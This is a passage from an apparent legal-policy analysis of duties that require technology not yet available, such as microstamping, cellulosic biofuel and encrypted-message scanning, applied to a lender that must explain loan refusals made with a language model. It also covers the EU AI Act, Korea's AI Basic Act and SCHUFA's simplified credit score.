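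The state won its case, but by 2023 no manufacturer in the world made a semiautomatic pistol with microstamping, even though the law then required only one mark instead of two. The US District Court for the Central District of California found in its *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2023) that the state had not approved any new semiautomatic pistols since May 2013. Every handgun on the state's approved list was an older model that the legislature had exempted. The judge blocked the microstamping requirement and two others because the state had not shown that they fit the country's historical tradition of gun regulation, as the Second Amendment requires. The impossibility of complying mattered as evidence of how heavily the rules burdened a constitutional right. The California Supreme Court had left room for this kind of challenge, but a lender would have trouble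 finding a constitutional right to use a language model to refuse loans.

Six months later, California replaced the old requirement with a new one. According to the California Department of Justice's *Senate Bill (SB) 452 Microstamping*, dealers will have to make sure that semiautomatic pistols made or delivered to them from 1 January 2028 carry a microstamping certification. The duty takes effect only if the department finds that the technology works and that the parts or the guns are commercially available. In July 2025, the department announced that the technology was viable, because an engraved firing pin can leave a unique set of characters on a spent cartridge case.

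The decision on availability is due by July 2027, but the timetable may be slipping. The department was supposed to give grants or contracts to licensed makers of the parts by 1 July 2026. A month later, Edwards (2026) pointed out in *California Microstamping Deadline Quietly Passes. What Happens Next?*, published on a gun-rights site, that the state had announced none and that the statute sets no penalty for missing the deadline. Even a working pin may not help catch many criminals. Cat Outdoors' *A Sharpening Stone Defeats the Tech California Wants on Every New Pistol* reports on a letter from NIST, the federal standards institute, about the technology's weaknesses, though NIST also acknowledges positive studies in California and New Jersey.

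The 2025 finding suggests that part of what the industry called impossible was only undeveloped. It doesn't settle whether the 2007 rule was impossible to meet, because it covers one mark from a firing pin and the original law required marks in two places. Manufacturers had little reason to develop the technology, since they could keep selling their old models in California and their new ones everywhere else. A judge can't easily tell whether a firm that has not done something for ten years was unable or unwilling to do it, and would have the same difficulty with an unexplained loan refusal.

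### Fuel that nobody made

Unlike gun makers, American oil refiners could not work on the missing technology themselves. In 2007, Congress required them to buy growing volumes of cellulosic biofuel, made from material such as switchgrass and farm waste, although nobody was producing it commercially. A refiner that fell short had to buy credits, as Hargrove (2013) explains in *D.C. Circuit Reviews EPA's 2012 Renewable Fuel Standard Rule*. But Congress also required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to project each year how much of the fuel producers would make, and to lower the requirement to match if the projection was below the volume in the statute.

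The table's figures are in millions of gallons. Congress set its volumes in ethanol-equivalent gallons, so they are not exactly comparable with the other figures.

| Year | Volume in the statute | Estimate by the federal energy statistics office | EPA's projection | Actual production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 2011 | 250 | 3.9 | 6.6 | 0 |
| 2012 | 500 | 6.9 | 8.7 | Not in the court's figures |

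The refiners' trade association challenged the projection for 2012. In *American Petroleum Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Williams (2013) wrote for the federal appeals court in Washington that the agency had exceeded its authority. The agency could depart from the statistics office's estimate and could rely on the producers' own forecasts if it treated them with caution. But it had said it was balancing uncertainty against the aim of "promoting growth in the industry". Congress had asked for a prediction of what would happen so that refiners would not have to buy more fuel than existed or pay for failing to. The agency therefore had to aim for accuracy and could not deliberately run a bigger risk of guessing too high than too low.

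The agency defended its optimism as technology-forcing. A technology-forcing rule requires more than industry can presently do so that industry will develop the means. Courts had upheld several such rules, but Williams distinguished them because they put pressure on the firms that had the expertise. He summed up the message to fuel producers in this case as "If you fail, we'll fine your customers." Those customers were refiners, "captive consumers" of a fuel that other companies had to invent and would profit from.

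The lender in version B is in something like the position of the refiners, and the model's developer is in that of the producers. Colorado may fine the lender for failing to explain a general-purpose model whose developer has no duty to give the lender information. The lender can complain to the developer or look for another one, but it can't do the research itself. A large developer that sells to every industry may not change its models much in response to complaints from some lenders.

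The comparison fails because the refiners were captive and the lender is not. Refiners had no other way to get cellulosic biofuel produced and could not escape the requirement by changing how they refined oil, whereas the lender can go back to a scoring model. The refiners also won because Congress had written a safety valve into the statute and the agency had misused it. The court left the statutory volumes unchanged, and without the safety valve the refiners would presumably have had to keep paying for fuel that did not exist.

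The case also suggests that a regulator who justifies an explanation duty by forecasting progress in interpretability might be able to defend the forecast once, but would find it harder after several years without that progress. Biofuel companies argued that the refiners should have sued a year earlier, when the agency first used its prediction method. Williams disagreed, because a method of prediction "can look more arbitrary the longer it is applied", and the agency had just used this one to predict 6.6 million gallons for a year in which none was produced.

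### When the law may demand what does not exist

Technology-forcing laws are still legitimate. Legal Planet's *California Supreme Court Rejects Ploy to Limit the Legislature's Authority*, by an environmental lawyer who had supported California in the handgun case, calls such laws the "bread and butter" of health and safety regulation. The classic examples come from the Clean Air Act, which Congress rewrote in 1970 with deadlines that industry said it could not meet.

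In *Union Electric v. EPA* (1976), a St. Louis power company asked the courts to overturn the EPA's approval of Missouri's plan for limiting sulphur dioxide, arguing that it could not meet the limits. It said that low-sulphur coal had become scarce and that the equipment for removing sulphur from smoke was unreliable and extremely expensive. The US Supreme Court refused because the Clean Air Act listed the conditions a state plan had to meet, and feasibility for each plant was not among them. Congress had meant to force companies to develop controls that looked infeasible at the time, and had accepted that some plants might close. The company could still ask the state for a variance, or raise its difficulties when the EPA enforced the limits. Two justices agreed about the statute but doubted that Congress would want to cut off a city's electricity.

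Carmakers did better in *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). Congress had ordered a cut of about 90 percent in two pollutants from new cars by the 1975 model year, but it let manufacturers ask for one more year if the technology was not available despite their good-faith efforts. The EPA refused the extra year. The appeals court in Washington sent the decision back because the agency's forecast rested on assumptions it had not justified and the National Academy of Sciences had been more pessimistic. The court also reasoned that a needless delay would slightly worsen air pollution, while a wrong refusal might stop production at a major manufacturer. The agency then granted the year and set interim limits, and many 1975 cars came with catalytic converters.

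American courts seldom ask in the abstract whether a duty is possible. They look at where, if anywhere, the legislature made feasibility a consideration, and if they find a feasibility clause (wording that limits a duty to what is technically possible), they hold the agency to it. The carmakers could argue feasibility because Congress had provided for it, while the power company could not do so at that stage because Congress had left it out. The cases of the refiners and the gun makers followed the same pattern.

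Williams's distinction is also less clear in these cases. Power companies mostly bought their smoke-cleaning equipment from specialist makers, so Union Electric was a customer too. Pressure on customers can work if they are numerous, rich and willing to pay, and if someone is close to having the product. Lenders would put more useful pressure on developers by demanding tools for rerunning edited files than a faithful ranking of every influence, because developers already know how to build those tools.

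Williams repeated a test from earlier cases. When an agency bases a standard on future technology and nobody has a theoretical objection, the agency must identify the major steps that remain and give plausible reasons for thinking that industry can complete them in time. Catalytic converters could pass this test, and so could reruns of edited loan files. A reliable ranking of everything that influenced a language model's output probably could not, because a regulator would struggle to identify the steps, let alone estimate when industry could complete them. The teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic that might have identified those steps now prioritize narrower problems. Caraker and colleagues' theorem is also a theoretical objection to some kinds of ranking. However, the test applies to federal agencies, and a legislature can impose a requirement without meeting it.

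### Adjusting the duty in Europe

European courts take a different approach to a duty that a firm can't perform as written. They interpret the duty in light of what the firm does. The leading case is *GC and Others v CNIL*, which the Court of Justice decided in 2019. Four people had asked Google to remove links from the search results for their names. The linked pages dealt with a criminal conviction, a past role in the Church of Scientology and a politician's alleged affair, among other things. Google refused, and CNIL, the French data protection authority, declined to intervene.

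EU law prohibits firms from processing data about matters such as religion, politics and sex life unless an exception applies, and it restricts the use of data about crimes. Read literally, the law would have required Google to check every page on the web for such data before listing it, which no search engine could do. The Court held that the prohibition covers search engines, but only within the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". Google is responsible for showing a newspaper article to anyone who searches for a person's name, but not for what the newspaper publishes. It therefore has to check the link when that person asks, and weigh the person's privacy against the public's interest in finding the page.

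The lender may well quote those words, since it cannot look inside a model it rents. I doubt a court would be very sympathetic.

Any general search engine would have had Google's problem, whatever its design, whereas the lender's problem results from its choice of model. The Court also changed only when Google had to act, and Google still had to comply in full once somebody made a request. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court refused to excuse a firm on the grounds that its calculations were complex. The 2019 judgment might still help in limited ways, for example by persuading a court to accept tests on edited files from a lender that has no access to anything deeper.

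A related dispute concerns people's rights over what a language model has learned about them. In April 2024, the privacy group noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT kept giving the wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI had said it could not correct the date and could only block information about the person. The group argued that if a company can't make its system comply with the law on accuracy, it may not use the system to produce information about people.

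The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, a discussion paper from the same year, avoids the problem by concluding that a language model stores no personal data. A model splits a name like Mia Müller into the pieces "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and its parameters reflect how likely one piece is to follow another in a given context. Unlike an IP address or an exam script, the paper argues, these relationships do not refer to anybody. People therefore have no right of access to the model itself and no right to have it corrected, but they do have those rights over what goes into the system and what comes out. If a company's chatbot makes a false statement about someone, that person can demand that the company correct it.

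This is convenient because the commissioner also notes that nobody can adjust particular parameters without risking the whole model's performance. No developer could reliably honour a right to have them corrected. The paper arrives at duties that firms can perform, though it does not argue from impossibility.

The argument about pieces of words is less convincing. Any computer file stores a name as a string of small codes, and a model that reliably gives a celebrity's birthday must contain that information in some form. The commissioner replies that no key exists that would restore the training data completely. That is true of the data as a whole, but an individual only cares about the part concerning her. Researchers have also got models to reproduce training text. The commissioner discounts this evidence because such attacks take expertise, money and access to the original data for comparison.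 The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, was more cautious in December 2024. It said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities have to judge each model by how easily somebody could extract the data.

Hamburg's position does not help our lender either way. The loan file is an input and the recommendation is an output, so the applicant has her full rights over both. Her right to an explanation applies to the decision about her, whether or not the model stores anyone's personal data.

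### "Use another model"

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US federal regulator, concluded that creditors must give specific reasons for refusing credit even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. It said that a creditor's failure to understand its own methods is no defence, and that the law does not permit creditors to use a complex algorithm if doing so means they can't give accurate reasons.

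The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B stayed in force, and the commentary still requires lenders to disclose the factors "actually considered or scored". The lender therefore has the same duty, but the bureau is less likely to enforce it. Applicants can still sue under the act, and a judge could adopt the bureau's old reasoning because it follows from the text.

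Behind the circular is an argument that runs as follows:

1. The lender must give accurate reasons whenever it refuses someone.
2. Some ways of deciding on loans allow it to do so.
3. Nothing stops the lender from using one of them.
4. So the lender can perform the duty, and if it finds itself unable to, that is its own doing.

Judges are used to this sort of argument. A company that shreds its accounts can't use their absence as an excuse in an audit. The argument also fits Fuller's example of blasting, since nobody has to use a language model to decide on loans. The facts support it too, because American lenders have sent out reasons for refusals since the 1970s, mostly using models that a person could read. For an ordinary loan, I think the argument succeeds against version B.

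It has limits, and they all concern the third step.

For some tasks, no interpretable model works well. Speech-to-text software, for instance, works well only as a large neural network. If a law required a faithful account of why the software transcribed "fifty" as "fifteen", a firm could comply only by using human typists instead. The duty would then effectively ban the technology for that use. A ban may be the right policy, but legislators should have to argue for it openly, and a duty to explain lets them impose one without doing so.

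In lending, a readable model exists but may serve some applicants worse. Suppose that of 1,000 people with no credit history, a points table approves 100, while a language model that reads their rent payments and job contracts approves 300 with no more defaults. A lender that uses the points table instead of the language model can explain every refusal perfectly, but it refuses 200 more people. The lender can still perform its duty to explain, so the extra refusals give it no defence in court. But they are a reason for legislators to ask whether the explanations are worth the lost loans, particularly since applicants bear most of the harm.

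A lender may also not know which models it is allowed to choose. A points table is clearly safe, but Version A is less clearly so because the lender relies on feature attribution for its reasons. A lender can follow an instruction to use only models it can explain, but the instruction is vague about everything between the points table and the language model. Fuller lists vagueness as a separate way to fail at making law, and regulators could fix the vagueness here by saying which tests they will accept.

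The lender may also have had little choice about which score to use. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy a large share of American mortgages, have long required lenders to obtain particular credit scores, and the firms that produce those scores keep their formulas secret. The system works because each score comes with a short list of the factors that lowered it, which the lender passes on without being able to check. In this case it makes sense to place the duty on the firm that produces the score, which is consistent with Williams's reasoning about refiners.

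A court should excuse a lender only from what it could not have prepared for. An applicant may ask for an explanation months after her refusal, when the developer has already retired the model that assessed her file and the lender can no longer rerun it. The developer's decision to retire the model should not excuse the lender, because developers do this often and a lender that rents a model should expect it. The lender could have run edited versions of her file on the day of the refusal and kept the results.

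The argument is hardest to defend when the alternative to the model is a person. A loan officer who refuses an applicant may cite the debt ratio without knowing that the sentence about religion influenced her. If "actually considered" means whatever caused the decision, neither she nor the lender in version B can be sure of complying, and only lenders that follow a mechanical table can. Courts have never read the rule that strictly for people. They accept the officer's stated reasons unless someone produces evidence against those reasons.

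A lender could reasonably ask why its model should face a stricter test than a loan officer. One answer is that the test is stricter only because the model can be tested in a way an officer can't. The lender can run the same application through the model a hundred times, with and without one sentence, whereas an officer would remember having read it. Since the lender could have run this check before it sent the letter, it can't plead that the check was impossible.

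## Laws written around missing technology

When a legal duty is impossible to meet, American judges mostly look for a provision in the statute that excuses compliance, and they seldom create an excuse of their own. Much therefore depends on how the statute is drafted. Suppose legislators begin with a flat rule that a lender must state the true principal reasons for every refusal. If they know that nobody can yet do this for some models, they can qualify the rule in at least five ways.

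| Device | What it adds to the lender's rule | Who decides what is feasible | Who has to prove it | Does the duty tighten as methods improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility clause | "as far as technically feasible" | The lender at first, then a regulator or court | Often unstated, though the lender has most of the evidence | Yes, if somebody notices the improvement |
| Softening words | "where appropriate" | The same people, with more room to disagree | Usually unstated | Only if regulators or courts read the words more strictly |
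| Reference to the state of the art | "using state-of-the-art methods" | Experts, mostly through technical standards | The lender, if it has to demonstrate compliance | Yes, about as fast as the standards change |
| Postponed date | "from 2 December 2027" | The legislature, in advance | Nobody | No, the whole duty starts on one day |
| Trigger | "once the regulator certifies a method" | The certifying body | The certifying body | Once, when the duty starts |

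California's microstamping law had a trigger, and the biofuel statute's yearly waiver worked like a feasibility clause with a number in it.

If the science is slow, a trigger leaves the applicant without an explanation until somebody certifies a method. A postponed date puts the risk on the lender, which must comply in full on that date even if no method exists. A feasibility clause gives the applicant whatever explanation is possible at the time, but she may have to argue about how much that is.

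"State of the art" can mean several levels of demand. In a 1978 case about a fast-breeder reactor at Kalkar, Germany's Constitutional Court distinguished three formulas in German law. "Generally accepted rules of technology" means what most practitioners already do, so it lags behind the best methods. "State of technology" means the most advanced workable methods, even if most firms have not adopted them. Nuclear law used the third, "state of science and technology", which required an operator to take whatever precautions scientists thought necessary. If nobody could build them yet, the operator got no licence. Colorado's draft rules treat an unexplainable model in much the same way.

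### Korea's explanation plan

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires explanations only as far as they are technically feasible. Operators of "high-impact" AI, which includes loan-screening systems, must establish and carry out an explanation plan covering the AI's final results, the main criteria behind them and an overview of the training data. Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* translates the qualifier as "within technically feasible limits". Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) summarises the duty as providing a "meaningful explanation", which makes it sound firmer than it is. The Act's statement of principles says that affected people should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation, but only as far as is technically and reasonably possible.

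The limit mainly affects the criteria. The lender knows what its system recommended, and whoever trained the model can describe the training data from records. In version A, the lender can use feature attribution to name the main criteria. In version B, it can report what happened when it reran the system on edited files, and the clause presumably excuses it from the rest.

The duty is partly a management-based rule because the operator must write a plan and follow it. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes the draft decree, notices and guidelines that filled in the details in September 2025. Under the drafts, operators should explain the model's limitations and how users should interpret its output. They should also keep an internal overview of the training data, covering its types, sources, processing and representativeness, and whether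 any of it is synthetic. They must post the main contents of the plan on their website, excluding trade secrets, and keep the supporting documents for five years. The National Information Society Agency published practical guidelines on the day the Act took effect, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*.

Baker Botts reports many rules about paperwork but no test for what counts as technically feasible. In practice, the operator makes the initial decision when it writes the plan. The minister can investigate a suspected breach, as the Korean law firm Shin & Kim notes, and a court would make the final decision. The ministry would probably have to show that the lender could have explained more, which is difficult when the lender controls the model and the records.

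The posted plans could help with this, provided someone at the ministry reads them. If two lenders use the same language model and only one tests edited files, the ministry can cite that lender's plan as evidence of what is feasible. The clause's requirements would then become stricter as some firms improved, without any change to the statute.

A larger problem is that the applicant may not be the person who gets the explanation. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, argues that the ministry's rulemaking changed whom the Act protects. The Act originally protected "affected persons" from the firms that develop and deploy AI. The rules instead protect "users", including businesses further down the supply chain, from providers and distributors. A lender that buys a model and runs it on applications could therefore count as a protected user. It would receive an explanation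 from its supplier and owe the applicant none under this Act. Park objects that developers end up protecting sophisticated businesses that often control how the system operates. The country's presidential AI council has called for amendments to fix this.

Even where the lender has duties, the draft decree let the lender count the developer's measures as its own, provided they were the required ones and the lender did not substantially change what the system does. This is sensible for an overview of training data but works badly for explaining a particular refusal, because the developer never saw the applicant's file.

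Korean applicants have another route. Since 2020, the country's credit information law has let people ask for the main criteria of an automated credit assessment. The feasibility clause in the AI Basic Act does not limit that right.

### Qualifying words in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has no general feasibility clause for explanations. It has softening words scattered through several articles, and they do different things.

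Under Article 13(3)(b)(iv), the instructions for use must describe, "where applicable", the system's technical capabilities for providing information that helps explain its output. The provider of version A would describe its attribution tool here. If version B had no such tool, its provider could plausibly leave the item out. But "where applicable" does not qualify Article 13's general transparency requirement, so a system without such a tool may still be unlawful.

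Article 14 qualifies its oversight requirements with the words "as appropriate and proportionate". These words probably don't relax the requirements for firms with opaque models. The article ties the strength of oversight to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use, and none of these justifies less oversight just because a model is hard to understand. If anything, a language model that decides loans with little supervision needs more oversight than a points table.

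The same article requires providers to take into account the interpretation tools and methods available, but doesn't specify to whom they must be available. Under Article 8, systems must meet all these requirements in light of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". In the German court's terms, this standard falls somewhere between what most practitioners do and the best workable methods. European standards bodies will settle much of what it requires, because a provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply. A provider must also demonstrate compliance when an authority asks, so the burden of proof is clearer than in Korea.

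Legislators removed one impossible demand before they passed the AI Act. The European Commission's 2021 proposal required training, validation and testing data to be relevant, representative, "free of errors and complete". No lender's loan records meet that standard. Some borrowers gave the wrong income, some repayments went to the wrong account, and the records never show whether rejected applicants would have repaid. The final text of Article 10(3) requires data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete in view of the system's purpose.

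The phrase "to the best extent possible" softens the rule but leaves it fairly demanding. A provider that finds errors has to correct those it can, and the standard will rise as tools for finding errors improve. The phrase also makes it harder for a lender to argue that Article 86, the applicant's right to an explanation, has a similar limit, because legislators could have included the same words there and did not.

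### Sixteen more months

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The regulation's preamble attributes the postponement to delays in preparing standards, common specifications and guidance, and in setting up national authorities. According to the preamble, starting on time would have raised compliance costs too much. It does not give a need for more time to learn how to explain complex models as a reason.

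Under the Commission's November 2025 draft, the rules for uses such as credit scoring would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready, or on 2 December 2027 at the latest. The final regulation kept only the fixed date. Firms can plan around a fixed date more easily, but the duties will now start even if the standards are late again, unless legislators postpone them a second time.

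Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes to the EU AI Act "more cosmetic than real" and says they only gave Brussels more time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and wanted those demands changed. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* also notes that the core requirements remain.

The criticism is mostly right about explanations. Postponing the deadline is reasonable when a standard is missing, because a committee can finish one by 2027 if it works hard enough. But nobody can promise a missing scientific method by a given date. The provider of version B will face the same legal wording in December 2027 that it would have faced in August 2026, although better standards could help it by settling which tests are good enough.

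Legislators were willing to change other demands in the regulation. The Act used to require firms to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Firms now have to take measures to support the development of that literacy, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level.

Since 2 December 2026, the regulation has also banned AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. If a system is not intended for this but could foreseeably produce such material, its provider needs reasonable and adequate safeguards. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or make it sufficiently unlikely. Installing the usual filter is therefore not enough if the filter doesn't work. An explanation duty modelled on this one would require the lender to use the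 best available tests and to show that the reasons they produced held up.

The delay matters to applicants mainly because it gives providers sixteen more months to bring systems within an exemption. The Act exempts most high-risk systems that were on the market before the start date, until someone significantly changes their design. Selling one unit in time also exempts later units of the same type and model. If a provider launches version B in November 2027 and leaves the design alone, the lender could use it for years without the transparency requirements ever applying. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply, but private lenders have no such deadline. The exemption covers "operators", a term that includes deployers, so it may also block an applicant's claim under Article 86, though her rights under the GDPR would remain.

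The exemption is less useful to a lender that rents its model, because developers often replace language models and a new one may well count as a significant change. But it gives the lender a reason to resist improvements, including a redesign that would make the system easier to explain.

### Scanning encrypted messages

The United Kingdom combined several of these devices in the *Online Safety Act 2023*, a law unrelated to explaining AI. Section 121 lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, order a service to use approved technology to find child sexual abuse material, including in private messages. If those messages are end-to-end encrypted, only the sender and recipient can read them, not the company running the service. Ofcom can also order a service to use its "best endeavours" to develop or obtain technology for finding this material.

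While Parliament was considering the UK Online Safety Bill, Signal and WhatsApp threatened to leave the country unless they were guaranteed that they would not have to circumvent their encryption. In September 2023, a minister told the House of Lords that Ofcom would require scanning only where it was technically feasible. Tech Policy Press' *UK Online Safety Bill Enters Final Stages* described the statement as an acknowledgement that no sufficiently accurate and private technology existed. Context's *UK's Online Safety Bill is nearly ready and not everyone is happy* reported that the government appeared to have backed down.

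Parliament did not put that assurance into the section. Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) explains that the Act makes technical feasibility a consideration when Ofcom writes general codes of practice, but not when it sends a notice to a particular company. Ofcom has still promised in its guidance to consider feasibility before every notice. Ofcom must have regard to that guidance but can revise it, so companies have weaker protection than a clause in the statute would give them.

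Under the Act, Ofcom can send a company a notice ordering it to scan only after the government has approved minimum standards of accuracy and Ofcom, or somebody it appoints, has accredited a tool that meets them. Ofcom must also get a report from an outside expert, warn the company and let it respond, and conclude that the notice is necessary and proportionate. Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, reported on 16 November that the accuracy standards had come into force in September and that Ofcom had not announced any accredited tool. Three years after the Act passed, Ofcom has the power to order scanning but apparently no tool it can require companies to use.

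Accreditation will not settle whether scanning is feasible either. In its reply to the consultation, Ofcom said accreditation does not assess how a tool performs in a particular setting, such as an encrypted service. Ofcom will consider that when it decides whether to issue a notice, so companies, unlike California's gun makers, will be able to object at a later stage.

Ofcom's power to order a company to develop technology is more original. The company must try but need not succeed, and Ofcom must consider the company's size and the state of the technology when it sets deadlines. Ofcom must also publish an annual report that covers technology still in development. A microstamping law written this way would have given gun makers much less reason to wait. A law requiring explanations could similarly require large AI developers to work on tools for testing loan decisions, and a regulator to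 report each year on what those tools can do.

### When opacity reduces the duty

A clause that requires explanations only where they are feasible can reward a firm for using a model that nobody understands. A lender that uses a points table can state every reason for a refusal, so the clause requires it to. A lender that uses an opaque model can only describe its data and procedure and report the results of some reruns, so it may not have to provide more. A lender could therefore reduce its legal duties by choosing a less explainable model, or by keeping one after more explainable models become available.

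Messaging companies are in a similar position, because they chose the encryption that stops them from scanning. An amendment in UK Parliament's *Online Safety Bill* papers, part of a series by Lord Clement-Jones, would have accepted that choice by limiting certain duties to what was feasible "without making fundamental changes to the nature of the service", such as removing encryption. Parliament didn't adopt it. Under the Act, a company ordered to use approved technology must also make any design changes the technology needs to work effectively. Index on Censorship's *Breaking encryption is legally & practically unworkable* (2025) argues that such orders would in effect end access to encrypted messaging in the UK.

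So a test that ignores the firm's choice of design may amount to a ban on the design. For encryption, such a ban would seriously harm users, who want messages that others can't read. Borrowers don't choose a lender because its model is opaque, but they may benefit from the model's accuracy, and a legislature should count that benefit.

Defenders of feasibility clauses can reply that the test could be based on the best method available to anyone, not on what the particular firm can do. A lender then couldn't excuse itself by saying it had no specialists or had never bought the software. If a competitor gets reliable answers by running edited files through its model a hundred times, every lender with a similar model would have to do the same.

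This reply deals with lazy firms but not with the choice of model. No available method can reliably rank what influenced version B, so a lender that chose version B still has less to explain than one that chose the points table. To remove that advantage, legislators would have to define what is feasible by what any model for deciding on loans allows, not just the one the lender chose. The points table would then set the standard, and the clause would excuse almost no lender. Legislators would in effect be telling lenders to use another model again, with the same harm to applicants whom a simpler model serves badly.

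Lawmakers could instead excuse a lender from explaining its decisions only if it proves that explainable models serve applicants materially worse. A lender would have a decent case if its language model approved three times as many people with no credit history as a points table did, with no more defaults, but not if it approved only a few more. The lender should have to prove this because it has the loan records and can test both models on them. The excuse should also expire, so that the lender has to repeat the comparison against newer methods. British orders to use scanning technology already work roughly like this. They last at most three years, and Ofcom must review compliance before they end.

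"Available to anyone" also needs a definition when the lender rents a closed model, because only the developer can look inside it. If the test counts only methods that the lender can use, renting becomes another way to reduce the duty. If it also counts the developer's methods, the lender needs a contract that secures the developer's help, and a small lender may lack the bargaining power to get one. Legislators could avoid this by placing part of the duty on the developer.

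## How explanation duties change the models that are built

Suppose the lender in version B accepts that it can't explain its refusals and that no clause excuses it. It has four ways to respond:

- Switch to a simpler model, such as a points table.
- Switch to a language model that somebody has designed to be readable.
- Train the language model, or the software that writes its letters, to produce explanations that readers like better.
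- Stop using the model for decisions that carry the duty.

Legislators presumably wanted the first two responses, at least where they don't lead to worse decisions for applicants. In its withdrawn circular, the CFPB more or less told lenders to do the first. Nobody wanted the third. Whether the fourth is good depends on what replaces the model, and on whether the lender has stopped using it or only moved it somewhere the duty doesn't apply. Good evidence exists mainly for the shift to simpler models, and much of what people say about the other responses is prediction.

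### Germany's rebuilt credit score

SCHUFA, the German credit agency, used to run more than 50 scores with 250 criteria, according to IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany's SCHUFA credit score system?* *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a man who received a list of the scores SCHUFA had sent out about him in the past year. The scores sent to one bank alone put his estimated probability of meeting his obligations between 2.13 and 22.43 percent, and the letter didn't explain the difference. He sued, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice required explanations that people can understand.

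By then SCHUFA had replaced the system. Its modellers had been working on a single score since 2022, and heise online's *NextGen Scoring* describes what they planned to remove. They removed most interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. An application for a credit card had affected six factors at once, and they wanted to reduce that to two or three. They preferred factors where a higher number always means higher risk, such as the number of loans taken out in the past year. They also dropped factors that were hard to explain, including the number of credit cards a person has.

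Newer data alone would have made the score noticeably better at telling good risks from bad. Removing the awkward factors offset that gain, and SCHUFA expected the new score to be about as accurate as the old one. Its chief executive, Tanja Birkholz, also ruled out complex AI models because they would be harder to explain. The company kept logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability. SCHUFA was therefore removing factors from a fairly simple type of model, so its experience is weak evidence of what a firm loses by giving up a neural network.

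The new score started in March 2026. SCHUFA says the score ranges from 100 to 999 and has twelve criteria, each worth a number of points that anyone can add up.

It is harder to say whether the law caused any of this. The GDPR already applied when the project began, and Birkholz acknowledged criticism from politicians. But when the Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA's scores in 2023, Aussiedlerbote's *Schufa* quoted her as saying, "How we score is not affected by the ruling." The company's list of reasons mentions changes in consumer behaviour and people's wish for control over their data, but no statute, though a company has some reason not to credit regulators. Parliament passed Germany's new scoring provision in April 2026, too late for it to be the direct cause, according to Bundesregierung's *Auskunfteien und ihre Folgen für Verbraucherinnen und Verbraucher* (2026). General pressure for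 transparency probably helped, but nobody has shown that a particular explanation duty caused the change.

Simplification hasn't satisfied everyone either. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations, collects complaints from the new score's first months. Some people saw their rating drop although their finances hadn't changed, and got only general remarks when they asked why. One man with more than 300,000 euros in available funds and no debts scored 695. The federation chose striking cases, so they can't show how common such problems are.

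Several of these people knew which criterion had lowered their scores and objected to it. One, who had lost points for moving house, asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" He was asking for a justification, which adding up the points doesn't provide. Still, he could object only because he could see the criterion, which the man with the 2.13 percent could not.

### Do simpler models decide as well?

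SCHUFA gave up some accuracy. The computer scientist Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that such a sacrifice is usually unnecessary. On tabular data with meaningful columns, she says, neural networks and boosted trees often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules. The table sets out her main evidence, with SCHUFA for comparison.

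| Data | What the comparison was between | Difference in performance | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit defaults, in a 2018 contest run by the scoring company FICO | Black boxes with explanations added, and readable models | None | Rudin helped to build the readable model that won a prize there |
| Rearrests in Broward County, Florida | COMPAS, a commercial score with more than 130 factors, and three if-then rules on age, sex and past offences | Similar error rates | Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it is secret rather than complex |
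| Failures in New York City's power grid | Different algorithms on the same fixed data | At most 1 percent | The larger gains came from correcting the data |
| German credit files | SCHUFA's score with and without factors that are hard to explain | A gain in accuracy forgone | The article gives no figure for its size |

The FICO result bears most directly on version A. The organisers had told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards, because they didn't expect a readable model to perform as well. The COMPAS result is weaker evidence than it looks. Three rules can match an expensive product, but no learning algorithm produced COMPAS, so the comparison doesn't test whether complex learned models beat simple ones.

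Rudin's methods treat readability as something with a price. The program searches for the model $f$ that minimises

$$\text{error}(f)+\lambda\times\text{size}(f)$$

where the error is the share of past cases that $f$ gets wrong, the size is the number of rules in it, and $\lambda$ is the extra error the modeller will accept to have one rule fewer. With $\lambda=0.01$, a fourth rule gets in only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. On the Florida data, a program found the best possible list in under a minute. Other problems of this kind can be much harder to solve, and Rudin admits that many organisations have nobody trained to build such models.

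Rudin argues that many different models usually fit the same records about equally well, like the hundred loan models that Freiesleben and colleagues had in mind. If the set of such models is large and varied enough, it probably contains a simple one. This argument is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that a good simple model exists for a particular lender's data.

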